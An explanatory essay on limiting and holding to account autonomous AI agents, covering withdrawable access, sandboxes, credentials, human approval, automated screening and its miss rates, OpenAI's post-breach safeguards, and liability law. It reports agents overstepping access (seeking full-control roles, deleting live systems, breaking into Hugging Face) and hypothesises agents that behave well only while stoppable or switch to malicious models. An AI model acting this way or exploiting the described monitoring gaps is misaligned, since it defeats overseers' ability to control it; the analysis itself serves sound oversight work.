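People have a reason to delay granting a permission that may turn out to be irreversible. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in an economics paper, and Claude Henry did so in another. Both papers were about decisions such as building on unspoilt land. Land can't be restored once it is built on, but a developer who waits can still build later and can use whatever people learn in the meantime to decide. Waiting therefore has value even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

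This example applies the idea to an AI agent over two periods, say two years. If the agent is safe, its access produces a benefit of 10 in each period. There is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, in which case it works normally in the first period and causes a loss of L in the second. Anyone who waits one period finds out whether the agent is safe.

- **Granting access permanently at the start** brings 10 in the first period. In the second it brings a 90% chance of another 10 and a 10% chance of losing L. The total is 10 + 9 − 0.1L, or 19 − 0.1L.
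- **Waiting** brings nothing in the first period, then a 90% chance of 10, since nobody grants access to an agent that has turned out to be unsafe. The total is 9.
- **Never granting access** brings 0.
- **Granting access that somebody can withdraw** brings 10 in the first period. If people learn the truth by the end of it and can stop an unsafe agent in time, the second period brings 9, for a total of 19.

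| Loss if unsafe (L) | Permanent grant | Waiting | Never | Withdrawable grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| 150 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| 250 | −6 | 9 | 0 | 19 |

Waiting is better than a permanent grant once L exceeds 100, but a permanent grant is still better than never granting access as long as L is below 190. Between those values, someone who asks only whether the benefits outweigh the risks will wrongly choose a permanent grant, because they haven't considered waiting.

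The withdrawable grant is the best option, and its advantage shows how much a working off switch is worth. But the switch has to be reliable. If it fails with probability p, the expected value falls to 19 − 0.1 × L × p, so granting access beats waiting only if L × p is below 100. That means p must be below one in ten if L is 1,000, and below one in 10,000 if L is a million. Each of the four obstacles to withdrawal raises p.

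If people learn nothing by waiting, they will face the same gamble a year later, having given up a benefit of 10, so they should either grant access now (if L is below 190) or never. If tests catch only half of unsafe agents, waiting isn't the best choice in this example for any value of L. If they catch 80% and raise no false alarms, waiting is best when L is between 125 and 450. The value of waiting therefore depends on how good the tests are, and METR had doubts about Anthropic's tests.

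Being able to withdraw an agent's access does not help if the harm comes at once, as with a single large payment or a leaked secret. Waiting to grant access still helps, but only if people can find out whether the agent is safe without first giving it that access.

The example also assumes that whoever decides bears the whole loss. A developer who expects strangers to bear nine tenths of it has a selfish reason to wait only when L exceeds 1,000, ten times the proper threshold. That developer may sincerely conclude that releasing an agent is worthwhile even when it is a bad deal for everyone else.

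### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a limit to waiting in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can't foresee a technology's effects until it is widely used, but by then it is so entrenched that changing it is difficult and expensive. Hu and Long see this dilemma in agents that outlive their owners.

Simply postponing access has drawbacks. If people learn about agents mainly by using them, they may know little more after ten years of waiting than they do now. Researchers learned things from Anthropic's office shop that they had not learned from the simulated vending machine, such as how easily friendly customers could talk the agent into bad deals. Less careful developers may also release agents in the meantime, and then careful people would have given up the benefits without avoiding the risk.

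Collingridge's answer was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. For AI agents, this favours small trials with access that somebody can withdraw in practice, such as running one shop for a month with $500. Organisers learn from such a trial while the agent is still easy to control. The trial becomes misleading if they let it grow without reconsidering it, because people may depend on the agent by the time the results are in.

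Hu and Long try to get this knowledge even earlier. Their volunteers can talk to a simulation of their own agent, see how it handles a grieving relative or an impostor, and rewrite the instructions that work badly, all without activating a real agent. This is an easy way to find out what people would ask for, but it can't show how a real agent would interpret those instructions after 40 years of new memories and replacement models.

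Small trials have a similar limitation. An agent that behaved well only while someone could stop it would pass every trial run under that condition. Researchers would have to check for this in other ways, such as studying the model's internals, before they could treat a good record under supervision as evidence of how the agent would behave unsupervised.

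## Limits set before an agent acts

An agent's good record under supervision may be weak evidence of how it would behave alone, so it helps to have limits that work whatever the agent intends. Some limits prevent the agent from acting at all, while others let it act but intercept certain actions before they take effect. They differ in how much useful work the agent can still do, and some depend on a person paying attention.

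Suppose a firm pays a cloud company $40,000 a month for servers and storage, and asks an AI agent to cut the bill. The agent finds a database that costs $2,000 a month and that nobody has opened for 45 days. It concludes that the firm has abandoned the database and decides to delete it. But the database contains seven years of invoices, and deleting it would also delete its backups. The agent's reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't know that the accountants open the database once a quarter, as everybody in their department does.

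### Advice and isolation

The strictest limit is to allow the agent only to advise. The firm gives it a credential that lets it read bills and usage figures but change nothing. The agent lists the database among its proposed savings, and an engineer decides what to do. The engineer may not know about the invoices either, so this limit protects the database only if the advice leads somebody to ask other people about it.

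Advice also takes people a lot of time to check and carry out. If the agent proposes 200 savings and each takes ten minutes, the engineer has 33 hours of work. Some savings, such as switching off a server that is idle for an hour at night, disappear before a person can act on them.

A sandbox confines the agent's actions to a closed-off computing environment. This works well for programming, because the agent can write and test code on a copy of the firm's files, and a mistake ruins only the copy. It works poorly for managing the cloud bill, because the agent can change the firm's servers only over a network, and without a connection it can only give advice. If the firm permitted one connection, to the cloud company's control system, the agent couldn't send the invoices to a stranger, but it could still delete them through that connection.

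Sandboxes can also interfere with ordinary work. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox did not suit the task. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tasks such as running tests, and repeated requests to work outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. Isolation can also fail in a laboratory, as OpenAI's did before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Narrow and expiring credentials

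Cloud companies let an administrator choose which operations a credential allows, and on which resources. The firm could let its agent resize servers and switch them off, but not delete anything. The cloud company's software checks each request against these permissions, so the agent can't delete the database even if it concludes that the database is useless. However, the agent also can't delete storage that really is abandoned.

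A credential can also expire, say after an hour. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, and how long an agent can keep acting after its task is over. It doesn't help the accountants, because a deletion takes seconds.

Setting limits in advance is difficult because it requires knowing what the agent will need. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid rules contributed to 130 of their 290 reports, either by allowing too much or by blocking so much that people switched them off. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Agents may also try to use more access than the task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full control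 of the account, but an automatic check stopped it.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes permissions that change with the evidence behind them. The principal sets a ceiling that the agent's authority can never exceed. Below that ceiling, software tracks the facts that justify the agent's current authority. If one of these facts stops being true, the authority shrinks, possibly until the agent can only give advice, and it can grow again later. Each change in authority gets a new version number. Just before carrying out an order from the agent, the executing system checks the order's version number and rejects the order if the number is out of date.

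Suppose the firm allows deletion of any database that nobody has opened for 45 days. On Monday the agent queues the deletion of one, and on Tuesday an accountant opens it. The permission lapses, so the order fails when it comes up on Wednesday. But if the accountant doesn't open the database until the following month, the deletion goes ahead. The method protects against a change in the facts only if somebody has listed those facts as relevant. Shajari has tested it only on simulated trading.

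### Spending caps and second signatures

A bank can refuse any payment above $100, or any that takes the day's total above $500. These caps limit a sudden loss, such as Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer, better than a steady one, since $500 a day still adds up to $182,500 a year.

A spending cap would not stop an agent from deleting the database that holds a firm's invoices. Deleting it costs nothing and lowers the firm's bill, so the agent would appear to be doing well if judged only by spending. To protect the invoices, the firm would need to cap something else, such as how much data the agent can delete in a day.

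A co-signature requires a second party to authorise the same act. Some cryptocurrency wallets pay out only when two of three key-holders sign, and a firm can require a second administrator to confirm each deletion. Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol combine a cap with a signature.

Co-signing slows down urgent work, and it helps only if the second signer knows something the first doesn't. For this database, an accountant would be a better second signer than another engineer. A second AI agent would be cheap and always available, but if it runs on the same model and is given the same usage figures, it will probably also conclude that nobody needs the database.

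### Holding changes back

Another option is to let the agent finish its work but keep the results provisional. Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS that does this for files:

1. Every file operation by the agent passes through YoloFS. When the agent alters or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. To the agent, the change appears to have happened.
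2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent sees damage, it can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
3. At the end of the session, the user sees the overall changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

YoloFS blocks the agent from opening sensitive files until the user gives permission, because reading a secret cannot be undone.

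Zhong and colleagues tested agents on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, but they were still on hold, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and needed less input from users. Eleven tasks is a small sample, but the invoice database would be a case like the three failures. An agent that thinks the database is abandoned will see nothing wrong with a report that it is gone, so only the user's review could save the database.

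YoloFS covers files on the user's own machine, but the firm's database is in the cloud. Engineers can use a comparable method there. They describe the servers and databases they want in software such as Terraform, which lists what it would create, change and destroy before it does anything. If the list includes destroying the invoice database, a reader has a fair chance of stopping it, unless that entry is buried among 200 lines. Neither method works for emails or payments, because they have no effect until somebody receives them.

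A delay lets an act go ahead unless somebody objects in time. Amazon's cloud service, for example, waits between 7 and 30 days before it destroys a customer's encryption key. Amazon could do the same with databases by taking them offline at once and deleting them later, so that anyone who still needed one would notice it was missing.

A delay has to last long enough for someone to notice the mistake. The accountants open the database about every 90 days, and the agent acts on day 45. A 30-day delay ends on day 75, about two weeks before they would notice. A 90-day delay would save the invoices, but it would cost $6,000 to store a database that might have been useless. Longer delays also make an agent less useful for urgent work such as trading, which is hardly possible if each order waits a day.

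### Asking a person each time

Human approval requires the agent to pause before each significant act until a person agrees. That person can judge each act on its merits and draw on knowledge the agent lacks. But Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

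The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer responsible for the firm's data. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because an agent that asks less often gets more done. But its usage data are consistent with the result. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, users had approved everything automatically in 80 of the 290 reports. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for the user to make a decision.

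The engineer could easily approve the database's deletion by mistake. The request, about the sixtieth that afternoon, is to delete something called "db-archive-02" and doesn't mention invoices. Even with a second reviewer, the two would still miss most dangerous commands. If each independently catches 13.6% of them, together they catch about 25%.

People seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to individual requests. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely about the plan's quality rather than its safety. Still, the gap suggests that a firm would do better to show its engineer one list of proposed deletions than to ask about each one separately.

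### Automatic screening

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. A separate AI model now decides whether the agent's actions can go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, routine actions such as reading a file skip this screening. The model first gives every other action a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, it reviews the action again at greater length. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

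The second look reduced the share of harmless acts that the system blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. This makes screening the least disruptive of the limits, but it misses some dangerous acts. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test in which screening missed far more of them than in Anthropic's own test.

| Dangerous acts in the test | Number | Share that screening missed |
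|---|---|---|
| Attempts to send private data out, generated for the test | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, the same ones the human testers saw | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases in which Claude overstepped at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Risky acts during vaguely worded clean-up jobs (the outside test) | 142 | 81% |

Screening did far better than the human testers on the commands they saw. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

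With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some code, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it erase the code's history.

The outside test consisted entirely of doubtful cases like this, such as clearing out old files or cancelling jobs. The agent ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model judged which acts were risky, with some human checking. Some risky acts never reached the screening model, and it missed 70% of those it examined. These jobs are the closest to the example, where a screening model could treat "Cut our cloud bill" as permission to delete an unused database and let the deletion through. Anthropic still recommends that people review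 high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

Screening actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up over many. OpenAI developed monitoring that follows an agent's actions over time, and tested it on replayed episodes in which a model had overstepped. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones minor.

### What the containment proof rules out

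Better screening should miss less, but computer science sets a limit to how good it can get. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The argument is short:

1. Suppose there were a perfect checker that could take any program and always answer correctly whether it would do harm.
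2. Take any program P. Write a second program that first runs P in a harmless simulation and then, only if P finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program is harmful exactly when P finishes. The checker's verdict on it would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. So the perfect checker can't exist.

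The result is correct, but people overstate it when they cite it as proof that nobody can contain AI. It concerns a checker that must judge every program, and many programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that only adds up a column of figures won't delete a database. A checker can also be useful without being perfect. If it approves only the programs it can prove harmless, it never approves a harmful one, though it rejects many safe ones too.

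A limit can work even when nobody can predict what a program will do. If the cloud company rejects every deletion request made with the agent's credential, the agent can't use that credential to delete the invoices. The cloud company can also stop any program after an hour without knowing whether it would ever have finished.

The proof counts against hopes of certifying a powerful agent once and then giving it unlimited access. Such certification would be unlikely even without the proof, because nobody has a formal definition of harm or a way to analyse a large model completely. Limits imposed from outside the agent can fail for a more ordinary reason, mistakes in the software that enforces them, as OpenAI learned in July.

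### OpenAI's safeguards since July 2026

After the break-in, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes three main changes.

The first change was stronger isolation, designed so that breaching one component isn't enough to give a model internet access. The second was monitoring that starts with detectors of a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI wanted an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The third change was to apply OpenAI's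 alignment training at more stages.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run.

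Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI went further in October and ended internet access for frontier models during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and release to customers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

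Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, notes that an earlier alert hadn't led to the expected halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the remedy, a central system connected to every research job that runs a model. Once somebody decides to intervene, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down, so its failure can't leave the models running unsupervised.

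The thirty-five seconds start only when somebody decides to intervene. Under the August targets, the alert and inquiry that precede that decision could take an hour, and an agent deleting a database would have finished long before then. A fast halt is most useful against conduct that takes hours or days, such as moving through another company's network. Preventing single destructive acts also requires limits on the agent's credentials.

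These safeguards also bear on whether laboratories should keep their most capable models for internal use. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this. The main argument for doing so is that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, and the company can stop every copy. Critics could reply that an internal model may work with the company's own code, computing clusters and security systems, which customers' agents never touch, and that fewer outsiders would see its mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test with reduced safeguards. Keeping a model internal therefore makes it safer only if the company restricts it at least as tightly as a model it sells.

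### What EU law requires

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's AI Act doesn't name agents, but its definition of an AI system covers them. Article 14 requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of how they are used, such as an agent that ranks job applicants. The paper lists coding and server-management agents under lighter duties, mainly about transparency and product security. The agent with the cloud bill would normally be in that group, so the Act wouldn't require anybody to oversee its deletions.

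Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective oversight possible, so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The article has no separate rule for irreversible acts, but it does require oversight to suit the risk and the system's autonomy. For irreversible acts, the sensible reading is that a person must be able to prevent them. The EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026, so developers have to interpret the requirement themselves.

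Under the Act's original timetable, these duties applied to uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such uses until December 2027 at the latest, in which case they wouldn't apply yet. The date doesn't affect most agents that manage servers.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may do more to protect the database. In force since 2018, it requires firms to be able to restore personal data promptly after a technical incident. If the invoices name individual customers, the firm should already have a backup that the agent's deletion wouldn't destroy. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, which would cover some recruitment agents today.

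Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That would exclude most self-modifying agents without owners from high-risk work, but enforcing the exclusion would require someone to receive the order to stop.

### Limits that work without a human behind the agent

This discussion assumes that someone gave the agent its task and can be asked about it. Without such a principal, some of the limits no longer apply.

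| Limit | Who makes it work | Does it work for an agent with no principal? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | A person who acts on the advice | No, unless outsiders choose to follow it |
| Isolation | Whoever runs the computer or network | Yes, while they maintain it |
| Narrow credentials | The owner of the system the agent wants to change | Yes |
| Spending caps | A bank, a payment company or a smart contract | Yes, if the agent can't raise its own cap |
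| Co-signatures | The other key-holders | Only while they are available and willing |
| Changes held for review | A reviewer | No, unless the reviewer works for whoever owns the data |
| Delays | A cloud company or smart contract, and somebody who may object | Partly |
| Approval of each act | A person who answers | No |
| Automatic screening | Whoever runs the screening model | Yes, if the model's supplier runs it |

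Requiring human approval is the limit that fails most clearly when nobody is there to give it. An unanswered request either stops the agent permanently or, if the developer has removed the need for an answer, has no effect. Claude Code prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and shuts down if it is running without a user, but a developer who wants an agent to run without people would choose other software.

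When an agent has no owner, the limits that remain are mostly set by whoever owns what the agent would change. Suppose a firm hires a self-sovereign agent to cut its cloud bill. The firm's administrator can still issue a credential that doesn't allow deletions from its database, and the cloud company will enforce it as strictly as it would against a human contractor. For deletions, at least, the firm is hardly less safe than before.

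Protection for people who never dealt with the agent has to come from the companies whose services it uses. The firm can restrict access to its own database, but nobody can issue a narrow credential for sending unwanted email to the public or publishing a fraudulent smart contract. Email providers can limit how many messages any account sends, cloud companies can limit how many servers a new customer rents, and banks can limit transfers. The cloud limits would slow an agent that was copying itself, as well as one that was making mistakes.

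Such companies can apply these limits to every customer without knowing which ones are AI agents. But each company's limits cover only its own service, and competition for paying customers gives it some reason to keep them loose. Unlike these limits, freezing an agent's money or demanding to know who is behind it requires someone to single out the agent first.

An owner can also set limits that still hold after they stop supervising the agent. Before releasing it, they could put its money in a smart contract that pays out at most $50 a day and stops paying if no human has signed a renewal for 90 days. If people stopped renewing the contract, the agent would eventually run out of money unless it had earned more elsewhere. Control Room follows the same principle when it halts models because the system itself has failed. In Automaton, by contrast, the agent keeps running for as long as it can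 pay, whether or not anyone is still watching.

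## Holding someone to account after an agent has acted

No set of limits stops every harmful act, so people harmed by an agent also need a remedy. Suppose a self-funding agent opens an online shop for refurbished phones. Over two months, 2,000 buyers in Germany, Brazil and Canada each pay it $60 in a stablecoin, and no phones arrive. The agent runs a downloaded model on rented servers, and the developer who launched it under a false name has vanished. Of the $120,000 it collected, the agent has spent $20,000 on computing, exchanged $40,000 for Bitcoin and kept $60,000 in the stablecoin.

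The buyers could try to trace the agent to a person, sue somebody who can pay, or get a company to freeze the money. A lawsuit usually needs a named defendant, so they would probably start with tracing.

### Tracing an agent to a person

Police can use a car's number plate to find its owner, even though the plate doesn't name the driver. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar ID for each instance of an AI system, meaning a running copy with its own user and history. The ID would contain a unique identifier and other information, such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents that the instance created.

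Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent makes scam calls through several sub-agents, some hosted by different companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police get a warrant for the hosting companies' logs and trace the sub-agents back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could often identify the user through internet addresses instead, so in this case the IDs mainly save time.

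An agent's ID leads to whoever is responsible only if someone has checked who is behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding. A service verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent or its actions. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, much as internet providers hand over customers' details in criminal investigations. But a leak or an overbearing government could expose people with good reasons for anonymity, such as whistleblowers.

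The ID system would not cover the phone shop's agent, because no hosting company issued it an ID. The 2024 proposal leaves agents that people run themselves to future work, and suggests that services could refuse or restrict anyone without an ID. That would put some pressure on the shop, which needs servers and a way to reach customers. But its developer could have borrowed or bought somebody else's ID.

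*Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that tying agents to humans is the only practical approach for now, because the law doesn't recognise an AI system as a responsible party. It finds that existing identity systems can show that an agent is valid and can be located, but not which human is liable for what it does.

### What the ERC-8004 register can prove

Blockchain developers have built a register of AI agents that needs no trusted intermediary. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard defines three public lists: one gives each agent an identity, another collects scores from its customers, and the third records independent checks of its work. The register has been live since 29 January 2026, and by 1 September it had 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses, according to an updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025).

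Most of those entries probably don't represent a working agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May. It looked for signs of Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
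| Share of reviewers flagged as fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no valid reviews left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A hundred such manipulations would cost the phone shop 27 cents on Base. Some of the flagged reviewers may be real people who behave alike, but the scores would be close to useless even after a generous correction for this. The list for independent checks might have helped, but it had not yet opened on any of the three blockchains.

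Nobody can erase an entry's history from the register, so an investigator could use it to connect the phone shop's wallet with other shops. The register also proves that whoever controls an entry has the right key, but not who that person or company is. An entry is a token that its owner can sell, so a fraudster can buy an identity with a good record. According to Ethereum's own text, the standard can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are "non-malicious".

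An entry also doesn't show which model is running. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds up a good reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model. The paper proposes combining a fingerprint of the model, continuing checks on whether the agent still behaves as expected, and a signed, time-limited authorisation from a human. That could expose a clumsy switch, but an agent that ships the first 500 phones and keeps the money for the rest might look normal until the complaints arrive.

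It may be more useful to limit how much a seller can gain from a false reputation. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score does not limit how much a buyer's agent can lose by trusting it, and proposes a limit based on how much trust honest participants have extended to the seller's part of the network. If they have extended $200 in total, a thousand fake accounts cannot raise the limit by praising one another. This method would not identify the phone shop's developer, but it might have ended the fraud after a few sales.

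### Who has to pay

Identifying the person behind an agent does little for the victims if that person has no money. The law can require payment under several rules, each of which fails under different conditions.

| Rule | What a victim has to show | When the victim gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Somebody's carelessness caused the loss | Nobody was careless, or nobody can prove it |
| Strict liability | The agent, or a defect in it, caused the loss | The defendant is missing or has no money |
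| Compulsory insurance, on top of either rule | Whatever the underlying rule requires | Nobody insured the agent |

Fault is hard to assign when many people shaped what an agent could do. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro, asked to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called the outage user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. A customer suing over it would have had to decide whether to blame the engineer, whoever set the permissions, or the agent's designers.

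Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm without proof of carelessness, but it deters people only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a developer with $10,000 launches an agent that has a 10% chance of doing $120,000 of harm. The expected harm is $12,000, but the developer expects to pay only $1,000. An insurer that covered the whole loss would charge at least $12,000, so a developer required to buy insurance would have to pay for the expected harm before launching the agent. The insurer would also have a reason to demand spending caps and working off switches.

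Hit-and-run drivers pose a similar problem to the vanished developer. Many countries compensate their victims from a fund that recovers its costs from all insured drivers. If one agent in 1,000 caused a $120,000 loss each year, a similar fund would need $120 a year per agent, less than a day's model time for the agents in Bottleneck Labs' business test. But the levy would fall on the honest owners who registered, and it would rise if fraudsters learned that somebody else would repay their victims. Ordinary insurance tends to exclude deliberate fraud by the policyholder, so a shop run by an agent might need a bond instead, a sum that a third party holds and pays out to cheated customers.

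### Blaming the AI's autonomy

A company with money may still argue that its AI acted by itself. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about bereavement fares. Medsker and Virmani recount that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. They add that his case was unusually easy, with one victim, one clear cause and a tribunal ready to hear it.

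California later wrote the same principle into statute. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the loss or that the loss was foreseeable, so this isn't strict liability.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, in force since December 2024, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove, but the European Commission has withdrawn it.

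*AI Identity* (2026) stated in April that no country had a liability framework for autonomous agents. That is true of frameworks designed for them, but general law already applies to agents with a known maker or operator, so the gap for those agents is smaller than the statement suggests.

These laws give the phone buyers almost nothing. California's rule denies defendants an excuse, but the buyers have no defendant. The European directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money paid for goods that never came, and it exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot find a solvent defendant, but only for the kinds of damage it covers. A German buyer could in theory sue the vanished developer for fraud, but no lawyer would take a $60 claim.

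### Freezing what the agent holds

A stablecoin's issuer can freeze the coins in a wallet by blacklisting its address, even without knowing who controls it. In 2023 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $225 million during an American investigation into a trafficking and fraud ring. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 American law, requires issuers to be technically able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order, starting no later than January 2027.

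If the issuer freezes the coins in time, it can save the phone shop's $60,000, which is half of each buyer's loss. But the agent could exchange the coins within minutes of seeing a police notice, while authorities in three countries might need weeks to agree on an order. It would help if one authority could request a short freeze immediately and justify it to a court afterwards.

Nobody can freeze the $40,000 in Bitcoin directly. An exchange can hold it if the agent tries to convert it there, but an agent that pays for servers in Bitcoin may never need to convert it.

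The cloud company can stop the agent, but wiping the server may destroy the only copy of the keys, and then nobody could recover the Bitcoin. On an ordinary server, investigators should copy the machine's memory before shutting it down, which would raise the possible recovery to $100,000, or $50 a buyer. If the keys are in a secure enclave, investigators can't copy them, and the authorities have to choose between ending the fraud and waiting for the agent to spend the money somewhere they can seize it.

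A freeze can also affect the wrong party. Hu and Rong report that courts have tried notifying unknown wallet holders by sending them legal papers as blockchain tokens. A person who received the papers could hire a lawyer and object, but an honest agent with no owner would have no standing to appear in court, even though it could read them just as easily. Hu and Rong argue that controls built into technical systems should be open to challenge, and a blacklist with no appeal would not meet that standard.

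### Ball's proposal to admit some agents

Policy writer Dean Ball (2026) compares self-sovereign agents to a new species entering an ecosystem, and thinks the law should allow well-behaved ones to operate. He argues that a complete ban would shut them out of legal work and push them into crime, much as the American war on drugs made the drug trade more harmful. He thinks governments should still act against agents that commit crimes.

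Ball's plan depends on lasting identities. An agent that works for a person would carry an identifier leading back to that person. A self-sovereign agent would have its own identifier, and if it broke the law, businesses would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets. Human users would need identifiers too, but Ball wants to preserve anonymous speech, so he would require them only for activities such as renting large amounts of computing or ordering synthetic DNA.

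Ball would also keep self-sovereign agents away from much physical equipment and perhaps from buying land. He doesn't want an agent to buy the houses on his street and bulldoze them. Restricting equipment would stop an agent from driving the bulldozer, but not from paying a person to drive it. To prevent that, the law would have to make contractors check who is ultimately paying for dangerous work, as banks already check their customers.

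The blacklist's more basic weakness is that a blacklisted agent can return under another name when a new identity costs less than a cent. Ball considers tying the penalty to the model instead, so that serious crimes by some agents would exclude every self-sovereign agent running on the same model. He thinks this would give AI systems that help build their successors a reason to align them well. But it would punish honest agents for other agents' crimes, and a criminal could discredit a rival's model by committing crimes with it. Making each new identity expensive seems fairer, for example by requiring a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats.

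### Whether self-sovereign agents are inevitable

Ball argues that such agents are inevitable because agents will soon have the necessary abilities, nobody can impose good alignment on every AI company, and some people intend to release such agents deliberately. If all three claims are true, somebody will almost certainly release one. But there won't necessarily be many, and the law could still affect the number, just as locks and prosecutions reduce burglary without eliminating it. Ball says the number is deeply uncertain because agents might not benefit from acting alone.

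Whether his argument against a ban is right therefore depends on how many launches the ban prevents. Suppose that without a ban there would be 1,000 self-sovereign agents and 10% of them would turn to crime, which makes 100 criminals. If a ban raises the criminal share to 60%, there are 120 criminals when 200 agents remain, but only 60 when 100 remain. With these shares, a ban reduces the number of criminals only if it cuts the number of agents to below a sixth of the 1,000.

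Bans on agents that own themselves would probably work better than bans on drugs. Drug laws are hard to enforce because millions of customers want a particular substance. Someone who wants a website built doesn't care whether the agent that builds it owns itself, and can hire one with an accountable owner instead. An agent that can't find legal work may turn to crime, but it may also run out of money and stop running.

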